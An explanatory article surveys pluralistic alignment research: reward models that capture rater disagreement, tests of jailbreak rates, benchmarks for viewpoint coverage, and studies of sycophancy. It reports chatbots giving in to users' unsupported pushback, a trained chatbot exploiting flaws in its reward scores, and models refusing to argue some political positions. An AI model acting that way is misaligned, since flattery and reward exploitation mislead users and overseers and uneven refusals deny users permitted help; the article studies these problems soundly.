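Siththaranjan and colleagues tested DPL on HH-RLHF, which combines comparisons about helpfulness with comparisons about harm. They trained reward models from Llama-2-7B, a small open language model from Meta. The objective was hardly hidden in the original data, because most prompts in the harm comparisons were attempts to provoke bad behaviour and the reward models could infer the objective from the prompt. The researchers removed this clue by having GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, relabel a random half of the data by the opposite objective. When GPT-3.5 judged by the same objective as the original raters, it agreed with them 63% of the time.

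With the mean-and-variance version, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harm data and 0.53 on the mixture. The categorical version gave lower values in the same order, at 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. DPL therefore detected the conflict without any record of which objective a rater had followed.

The team then scored 187 pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into helping with something harmful. Each pair had one safe answer and one harmful answer. The jailbreak rate is the share of pairs in which the reward model preferred the harmful one. Helpfulness accuracy is how often the reward model agreed with human raters about which response to an ordinary prompt was more helpful.

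| Training data | Reward model | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | Standard | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harm only | Standard | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Mixed | Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mixed | Mean-and-variance DPL, mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mixed | Mean-and-variance DPL, 1% quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Mixed | Categorical DPL, mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Mixed | Categorical DPL, 1% quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

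Ranking responses by a low quantile of the categorical version's predicted scores roughly halved the standard model's jailbreak rate but lowered accuracy by two percentage points. The improvement came from this cautious rule, since both versions of DPL did worse than standard training when they ranked responses by mean score. Under the same rule, the mean-and-variance version improved on standard training by only nine pairs out of 187.

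The researchers created this conflict deliberately, and the benefit would probably be smaller on the original labels, where the prompt reveals the objective. They also scored only existing answers and did not train a chatbot on the new scores. Such training favors responses that score well, which might include harmful ones to which the reward model wrongly assigns a narrow spread. When developers know which objective each rater followed, they can train separate reward models for helpfulness and harm and combine them openly. DPL is most useful when nobody recorded that information, or when raters read the same instructions differently.

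### What the spread leaves out

One rater judges both A and B, but DPL's formula treats their utilities as independent draws, as if a different person had judged each. Suppose everyone thinks A is worth 1 more than B, but generous raters value both responses more than strict raters do, so that each response's utility has a standard deviation of 2 across raters. A wins every comparison, but with the true means and standard deviations, the formula predicts that A wins only 64% of the time. To fit the data, training has to shrink the spread or widen the gap between the means. DPL's distribution therefore can't be read as the distribution of values people assign to a response, even when the model fits the comparisons perfectly.

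This is a serious problem for the low-quantile rule. In the Pell Grant example, we can say either that low-income students gain 10 from the information or that they lose 10 from not getting it.

| Description | Response | Low-income students (20%) | Other students (80%) | 1% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information is a gain | Tell | 10 | −1 | −1 |
| | Stay silent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Silence is a loss | Tell | 0 | −1 | −1 |
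| | Stay silent | −10 | 0 | −10 |

Each student makes the same choice under both descriptions, and telling students has the same average advantage of 1.2. But the low-quantile rule favors silence under the first description and telling students under the second. The comparisons used to train DPL split 80–20 either way, so it must give the same answer to both. Comparisons show how people rank responses, but a rule that protects people from bad outcomes also requires information about which outcomes are bad.

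### Adding labels for good and bad

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, prove a related result about the mean-and-variance version. Adding the same number to every mean leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. So does multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number, because the multiplier cancels in the formula. Comparisons alone therefore can't determine the zero point or the unit of the utility scale.

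For many purposes these changes don't matter, since they leave r² and the order of the low quantiles unchanged, and the safe answer above would still win. They matter if a developer wants a fixed cutoff, such as refusing to send any response whose 1% quantile is below zero, or wants to compare spreads between two reward models.

The formula allows more freedom than the proof covers. Raters compare responses to the same prompt, so each prompt's scores could have their own shift and stretch without changing any prediction. The winning response for each prompt would stay the same, but r² for the dataset and the ranking of prompts by disagreement would change. In practice, the reward model has to generalise across prompts, which limits this freedom but doesn't remove it.

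Fang and colleagues fix the scale by adding two coarse quality labels, called anchors, to individual responses. One records whether the response's utility exceeds a low threshold, and the other whether it exceeds a high one. If utility follows a normal curve, the chances of passing the two thresholds determine its mean and standard deviation. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1, and a response passes the low one 84% of the time and the high one 50% of the time. The low threshold is then one standard deviation below the mean and the high threshold is at the mean, so the mean and standard deviation are both 1. If the response passed the low threshold 98% of the time instead, the mean would still be 1 but the standard deviation would be about 0.5.

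Labels like these could also settle the Pell Grant ambiguity. If low-income students called the answer that doesn't mention the grants "bad", the omission would count as a loss. This only works if people mean roughly the same thing by "bad".

The labels in the experiments came from an existing reward model or from language models acting as judges. These labels can improve predictions, but they can't show how many people would call a response bad.

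The anchors improved accuracy on RewardBench, a test of whether reward models pick the better of two responses. With training data from MultiPref, a Bradley–Terry model scored 71.7%, the plain mean-and-variance model 73.2%, and the versions with anchors 78.4–82.1%. On a second benchmark, PPE-P, a version with anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 58.2%, below the Bradley–Terry model's 59.3%. Part of the gain on RewardBench may reflect the judges' knowledge, because the other reward models didn't receive the judges' labels.

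Fang and colleagues also trained a small chatbot on the scores, which the 2023 experiment did not do. A separate, larger reward model judged the results. The chatbot improved steadily with anchors, whereas with the plain mean-and-variance model it soon began to exploit flaws in the scores. In another test, the reward model picked the best of several responses, and its picks were better when based on lower quantiles. This is encouraging evidence for treating wide spreads with caution. But the judge gave each response a single score, so the experiment doesn't show whether people who disagree were better off.

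### Sets of reward models

Another approach replaces the distribution of scores with a set of reward models, each with its own consistent ranking of responses. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) gives each reward model a weight. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses A and B, the total weight of the reward models that rank A above B equals the share of raters who prefer A.

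In the three-response example from the Borda count theorem, 60% of raters preferred A to B, 60% preferred A to C, and 90% preferred B to C. Bradley–Terry scores couldn't match these shares, but three reward models match them exactly:

| Weight | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | A, B, C |
| 0.3 | B, C, A |
| 0.1 | C, B, A |

Each member ranks all the responses at once, as a person would, so this method doesn't need DPL's independent draws. It also doesn't need rater IDs, because it uses only the share of votes on each pair.

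Vote shares don't show which preferences occur together in the same people, though. If half of raters prefer short answers and half prefer formal ones, the two halves might be the same people or might not overlap at all. Different sets of reward models can match the same votes, and Halpern and colleagues aim only to find one such set, so developers can't assume that each model in it represents a real group of raters.

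Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general, even for one prompt with known vote shares. If an average squared error of ε in the vote shares is acceptable, a set of size proportional to 1/ε is enough, however many raters there are. Halving the typical error therefore takes about four times as many reward models.

Halpern and colleagues also prove that developers can remove extreme reward models, those that disagree with raters far more often than the best single reward model would, without losing much calibration. This helps exclude views that nearly everyone rejects, but a strict cutoff could also exclude the people the method is meant to represent. For example, if the same 80% of raters disagreed with the other 20% on every question, a reward model that sided with the minority would disagree with 80% of ratings, four times the lowest possible rate of 20%.

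In their experiments, they add reward models one at a time, training each new one to correct the remaining error. The resulting sets match vote shares better than the best possible single ranking, though that is a fairly weak baseline because a single ranking treats every pair as a 100–0 split. The reward models in a set also differ from each other, and each can be used to train a separate chatbot.

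### Personal reward models

If developers know who made each choice, they can model individuals. *PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes each person's preferences as a weighted mix of a few shared prototypes. Someone with a weight of 0.9 on a prototype that favours short summaries and 0.1 on one that favours long summaries will usually get short ones. The model learns the prototypes from everyone's comparisons, so a new user needs to make only enough comparisons to set their own weights.

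On a dataset of Reddit post summaries, PAL correctly predicted 92.8% of choices by people in the training data. For new people, it predicted 91.6% after ten comparisons from each. An earlier personalised method scored 91.0% for known people but only 55.3% for new ones. The test was easy, however, because the dataset defined preferences by length. The majority always wanted longer summaries, and the minority wanted shorter ones. Ten comparisons are plenty to tell those groups apart but may not be enough for someone whose taste depends on the topic.

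Personal models may not always need rater IDs. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that extracts the main directions of preference from anonymous comparisons, then asks each new user a few questions to decide how much each direction should count. The user's answers show which preferences go together in one person, information that vote shares lack. The experiments used simulated control tasks, such as driving and moving a robot arm, so it is unclear how well the method would work for chatbots.

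### Keeping disagreement in training

A simpler option is to keep every rating and use an ordinary training method. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025; published at AAAI 2026) tested how much this changes a chatbot's behaviour. The team recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who rated responses to gender-related prompts on five-point scales for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. Each person rated five of 1,761 responses, so each response had about three raters on average.

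The groups differed modestly. Men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 18% lower than women's, so if half of women called a response toxic, about 45% of men would. Black participants had 44% higher odds than White participants of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness, so if half of White participants gave a high rating, about 59% of Black participants would. Conservatives had 27% higher odds than liberals of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness. Raters also disagreed within each group.

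The team then trained seven open language models of 1 to 14 billion parameters with direct preference optimization, using five ways of handling disagreement. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored the toxicity of the trained models' responses from 0 to 1.

| Labels used in training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating | −0.229 |
| Majority label | −0.158 |
| One rater's label | −0.146 |
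| Only unanimous labels | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by about 53% more than majority voting did. Some of that advantage may come from the amount of data, since keeping every rating provides about three labels per response and majority voting provides one. With three raters and five possible answers, ties were common, and the researchers broke them at random. That probably explains why the majority label did little better than one rater's opinion. Unanimous labels did worst, but raters disagreed on about 85% of responses, so requiring unanimity discarded most of the data.

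Averaging the ratings did about as well as keeping every rating, even though, like majority voting, it gives only one label per response. An average shifts towards a lone rater's strong objection, which a majority vote can erase. The experiment is therefore good evidence against majority labels, but weak evidence that a chatbot needs a full distribution of opinion to become less toxic. Ali and colleagues did not test DPL, which would have to beat a simple average to justify its extra complexity for this purpose.

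## Choosing and testing what a chatbot does with disagreement

A developer who knows exactly how opinions differ still has to decide what the chatbot should say. *Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three goals. Overton pluralism means presenting the full range of reasonable answers. It is named after the Overton window, a political science term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. Steerable pluralism means answering faithfully from a specified perspective when asked to. Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as a specified population gives it.

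### One question, three goals

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of the field, compares the goals using a hypothetical question about whether a city should expand its car-free streets. Half of the population wants to expand them broadly, 30% want to do so with exemptions, and 20% want to keep current access.

An Overton-pluralistic chatbot describes all three positions in one reply. This suits requests for advice, because a chatbot that confidently offers one opinion can sway the user's judgement. To test such a chatbot, researchers need a list of the positions people hold. Wu and Bodhwani recommend measuring coverage, the share of those positions that appear in the reply, and validity, the share of the reply's positions that people support. A reply with all three positions and three others that nobody holds would have 100% coverage but 50%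 validity.

The main danger is false balance, because readers may take three paragraphs of equal length to mean that three positions have equally good evidence or equal support. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating the support or certainty behind each answer, although they note that language models struggle to do this.

A steerable chatbot can take an instruction such as "prioritise access for people with limited mobility" and argue consistently from it. This is useful for writing assistance and for users who want answers that fit their own values. Raters can judge whether an answer follows from an ethical theory, but testing whether it reflects the views of a group of people requires that group's real answers.

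Without them, researchers can mistake a stereotype for success. Suppose that drivers split 20–30–50 on the car-free streets, and that a chatbot's usual answers split 50–30–20. Told to answer as a driver, it switches to 0–10–90, which is a move in the right direction but too far. The total variation distance between the chatbot's answers and the drivers' answers, which is half the sum of the absolute differences, rises from 0.3 to 0.4, so the chatbot's usual answers represented drivers better.

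When asked the question many times, a distributionally pluralistic chatbot gives the three answers 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. Researchers might use it to try out a survey before paying people to answer it. It would be a poor customer-service agent, since two customers with the same problem could get different answers.

One distance score isn't enough to test this goal. Answers split 70–20–10 and answers split 50–50–0 are both 0.2 away from the population, but only the second leaves out a position that a fifth of people hold. Matching a population also means repeating its harmful views in proportion to their support. Sorensen and colleagues suggest excluding unreasonable answers first, but then the chatbot no longer matches the whole population.

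### Benchmarks with several scores

Most benchmarks rank models by a single objective. Sorensen and colleagues describe three kinds that don't.

A multi-objective benchmark has a separate score for each objective, such as helpfulness or harmlessness. A model stays at the top of the leaderboard unless another model is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. If three models score (0.9, 0.4), (0.6, 0.8) and (0.5, 0.7), the first two share the top place, and the third is excluded because the second scores higher on both objectives.

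A trade-off steerable benchmark tests whether one model can change its priorities on request. Suppose the benchmark weights two objectives 80–20 and then 20–80. A model that always scores 0.6 on the first objective and 0.8 on the second gets weighted scores of 0.64 and 0.76, for a total of 1.40. A model that can switch between (0.9, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.9) gets 0.80 each time, for a total of 1.60.

A jury-pluralistic benchmark estimates how much each person on a chosen panel values a response, then combines these utilities with a welfare function. Sorensen and colleagues give a family of such functions:

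w = (average of u^(1−α))^(1/(1−α))

Here u is a juror's utility and α sets how strongly the function penalises inequality. At α = 0 the result is the ordinary mean. At α = 1, where the formula would divide by zero, the function is defined as the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of the n utilities. As α grows without limit, the result approaches the utility of the worst-off juror.

| Response | Jurors' utilities | Mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
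|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divisive | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.1 |
| Compromise | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.6 |

The divisive response ranks above the compromise on the mean but below it on the other two measures. The order changes at an α of only about 0.2, so even a mild dislike of inequality favours the compromise.

No choice of α is neutral. The mean can favor jurors with extreme utilities, while the minimum gives each juror something close to a veto. Both require all jurors' utilities to be on the same scale. The geometric mean doesn't, because doubling all of one juror's utilities leaves the ranking unchanged, but it needs a meaningful zero, which can't be inferred from comparisons alone. Developers could estimate jurors' utilities with personal reward models, but Sorensen and colleagues would ideally have people check the results.

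### Does alignment training narrow the answers?

A base model is trained only to predict text, so it lowers its training loss by producing each continuation about as often as it occurs in the data. RLHF instead favours the responses that score highest. Sorensen and colleagues therefore suspected that alignment training makes models less distributionally pluralistic.

They compared models before and after alignment training on GlobalOpinionQA, a set of international survey questions, and on a 120-question personality test. They measured the gap between human and model answers by Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero for identical distributions. For Google's Gemma 7B, the distance to Japanese answers rose from 0.33 before training to 0.51 after. The distance between American and Japanese answers was 0.26, so even before alignment training, the model's answers were further from Japanese answers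 than Americans' were.

The distance rose for nearly every model and dataset. GPT-3 was the exception on the personality test, where the distance fell from 0.60 to 0.44. This result is hard to interpret because the researchers couldn't confirm that the earlier of the two OpenAI models was the base version of the later one.

In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) offered a more favourable explanation, that alignment training gathers views once spread across several answers into a single answer. They sampled five answers to each of 434 controversial yes-or-no questions from Llama 2 7B and from its chat version. The base model mostly argued for "yes" or "no", while the chat version presented both sides much more often. The chat version's answers were also about eleven times as long and more alike from one sample to the next. On a separate set of open-ended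 questions, the material that only the base model produced tended to be unhelpful.

The two findings are compatible, since a chatbot that always lists every position has lost distributional pluralism and gained Overton pluralism. However, GPT-4 judged the stances and the helpfulness. A label of "both" also doesn't show whether an answer omitted a third or fourth position.

Later tests confirm the loss on questions that divide people. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) asked 45 models to predict how groups of people answered questions from 20 datasets. A score of 100 is a perfect match, and 0 is no better than giving every option equal probability. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below zero.

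The researchers also compared 13 base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Tuning raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where people agreed, but the benefit shrank as disagreement grew. Tuning lowered scores above a normalised entropy of about 0.8, on a scale from 0, where everyone gives the same answer, to 1, where answers are evenly spread. The 50–30–20 split is in this range, at 0.94.

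In this comparison, Hu and colleagues read the base models' predictions from their next-word probabilities but asked most of the tuned models to write down percentages, which gave those models better scores. A chatbot could correctly state that opinion splits 50–30–20 and still give the most common answer every time. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better because scores rose with model size, but extra reasoning time made little difference.

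*Demographic Pluralism* (2026) found that opinion was often divided in GlobalOpinionQA, with no answer getting more than 60% support in 56.8% of question–country pairs. In these cases, models asked directly put too much probability on one answer. A method that predicts answers for several demographic groups and combines them came closer to the human split.

### Whose answers count

The claim that a chatbot reflects public opinion is incomplete without saying which public. Wu and Bodhwani call for anyone who claims pluralism to name the reference population, meaning the people whose judgements define success, and they illustrate why with two groups of equal size. In the first group 80% choose option A, and in the second 20% do. A model that predicts 20% for the first and 80% for the second gets the overall 50–50 split exactly right but reverses the opinions of both groups.

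This example is hypothetical, but models do predict specific groups' answers less accurately than the general population's. The leading models in SimBench scored an average of 9.9 points lower for people with a given level of religious practice and 1.2 points lower for people of a given gender. The researchers chose questions on which groups differed most, so the typical gap is probably smaller.

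Smaller groups also have more sampling error, so a model that exactly matches the answers of a few dozen people may partly be matching chance variation in who was sampled.

Wu and Bodhwani found 70 relevant works available by 14 October 2026. Only 29 specified both a goal and a real reference population clearly enough to classify. Some of these works count more than once below.

| Goal | Population as a whole | Country or region | Subgroup |
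|---|---|---|---|
| Overton | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Steerable | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Distributional | 3 | 10 | 5 |

The empty steerable cell may not matter much, because an instruction such as "argue as a utilitarian" doesn't refer to any population. The two empty Overton cells matter more, because no work in the survey tested whether replies cover the range of views within particular countries or subgroups. A reply that satisfies a national sample could still present only one of the views held by, say, older immigrants.

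### Measuring and training for coverage

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran the most thorough human test of Overton pluralism in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, which introduced OvertonBench. They recruited 1,208 people to match the US population by age, gender, ethnicity and party. Each participant wrote their views on three of 60 contested questions, voted on other participants' statements, and rated how well replies from eight models represented their views. They then grouped participants who voted alike and counted a reply as covering a group's viewpoint if the group's average rating was at least 4 out of 5.

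The score is the share of viewpoints that a model covers. On gun control, for example, the researchers found six viewpoints, so a reply that covered two of them would score 0.33. In a version weighted by group size, the same reply would score 0.66 if 66% of participants held those two viewpoints.

The eight models averaged 0.39. A model that covered exactly one viewpoint on every question would have scored 0.17, so the models typically covered two or three out of about six. Developers therefore have less reason to be reassured when a chatbot presents "both sides". Counting a viewpoint as covered if any of the eight models represented it raised the score only to 0.69.

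Seven of the eight models also had lower weighted scores than a hypothetical reply that satisfied only the largest group on each question. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that ratings within large groups may vary more, which makes the threshold harder to reach. The measure depends on people feeling represented, so a reply could mention a view but get no credit for it because the mention was too brief or cold. It also doesn't penalize replies for adding views that nobody holds.

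Political neutrality is a different goal from covering many viewpoints. Among seven models, those that people had judged less slanted tended to cover fewer viewpoints (the correlation between perceived neutrality and coverage was −0.41). Seven models are too few to establish a trade-off, but a bland centrist answer can seem neutral while omitting most positions.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues also tested whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could replace the human raters on the 15 political questions. They report a rank correlation of 0.88 between human and automated scores, but each test replaced the human ratings for only one of the eight models. When all eight are ranked by the paper's predicted scores, the correlation with the human ranking is only about 0.26. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came first by prediction and seventh by human rating. The human ranking is uncertain too, because the models' scores were close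 together, but the predicted scores are a weak basis for choosing between models without asking people.

Developers can train a chatbot directly to cover a range of perspectives. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, trained small open models to list several perspectives and then summarise them. A second model matched each perspective to at most one item on a reference list. Replies earned up to 1.5 points for covering the list, 0.3 for keeping perspectives distinct and 0.2 for correct formatting. Without the reward for distinctness, replies kept getting longer because adding text was an easy way to raise coverage.

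| Model | Coverage score on the researchers' test (0–100) | OvertonBench questions (0–1) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, asked for several views | 27.3 | 0.337 |
| Qwen3-8B after training, not asked | 47.2 | 0.428 |
| GPT-5.4, asked for several views | 39.2 | 0.441 |

Training clearly helped, and the gain carried over to new questions, but the small model's lead over OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.4 did not. The first test resembled the training data, for which a language model wrote the reference perspectives and people then reviewed them. A smaller Gemini model judged the OvertonBench answers, so these scores need human confirmation and aren't directly comparable with the 0.39 above.

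### Facts, safety limits and values that resist trade-offs

A chatbot misleads people if it lists several views on a question that has a correct answer. Sorensen and colleagues intend Overton pluralism only for questions without an established correct answer. Without that restriction, the claim that vaccines cause autism could count as reasonable if a fifth of people believed it, because they count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive evidence for it or if "significant swaths of the population would agree".

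Many questions also mix facts with values. Whether car-free streets reduce pollution is a factual question, but how much inconvenience cleaner air justifies depends on a person's values. A chatbot can state the evidence once and then explain why people who accept it still disagree.

A majority could endorse something dangerous, so a chatbot may need safety limits. The Roadmap allows developers to limit which answers count as reasonable and which perspectives a chatbot will adopt. This is sensible, but it gives developers a lot of power over which views are available.

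Existing limits on what chatbots will argue for look uneven. *POW* (2025) tested which political positions language models would defend. Most would not or could not argue for authoritarian positions, or for positions that were economically right-wing but socially liberal. Most would argue for left-liberal positions more extreme than their defaults. Safety might justify some refusals to defend authoritarianism, but it is hard to see how it would justify refusing to defend free markets.

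Some philosophers hold that certain values, such as liberty and equality, have no common measure and can't be traded off. Sorensen and colleagues concede that this view is incompatible with trade-off steerable benchmarks and with most of machine learning. Jury benchmarks also assume that utilities can be combined. A multi-objective benchmark avoids this assumption if it reports the scores without combining them, and an Overton-pluralistic reply can describe both values without weighing them against each other. Neither approach helps when a chatbot has to take a single action.

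### Giving in to each user

A chatbot could meet a population-level goal while telling each user only what they want to hear. Suppose everyone in the car-free streets example states their opinion and the chatbot agrees. Its answers across all users will split 50–30–20, matching the population, but no user will see a different view. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, argue that tests of pluralism should therefore also examine what happens when a user pushes back.

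One test used 198 two-turn conversations in which a user made a claim and then insisted on it without offering new evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved towards the user's position in 73.2% of them. Independent raters judged that it had a good reason for 18.4% of its revisions and simply gave in on 49.1%. GPT-4o moved towards the user's position in 81.4% of a subset of 100 conversations.

These figures don't estimate how often chatbots give in during ordinary use, because users applied pressure in every conversation. About a third of the users' original claims were also broadly correct, so moving toward the user's view may sometimes have been appropriate. Both models have since been superseded. The problem also arises when users don't insist. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* compared models' replies with the range of views in real online discussions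 and found that the replies covered less of that range as soon as the user revealed a belief.

*Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a training method that made a model less likely to side with users on all four datasets tested. One dataset describes each personal conflict twice, once from each side, so clearing both narrators counts as flattery and blaming both counts as being too critical. The new method produced the lowest rate of flattery among the methods compared, and about as many errors in the critical direction, so it hadn't simply taught the model to find fault.

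In another dataset, users say they intend to do something harmful. The researchers wanted the model to take an explicit position in these cases, because a user may read a balanced answer as approval.
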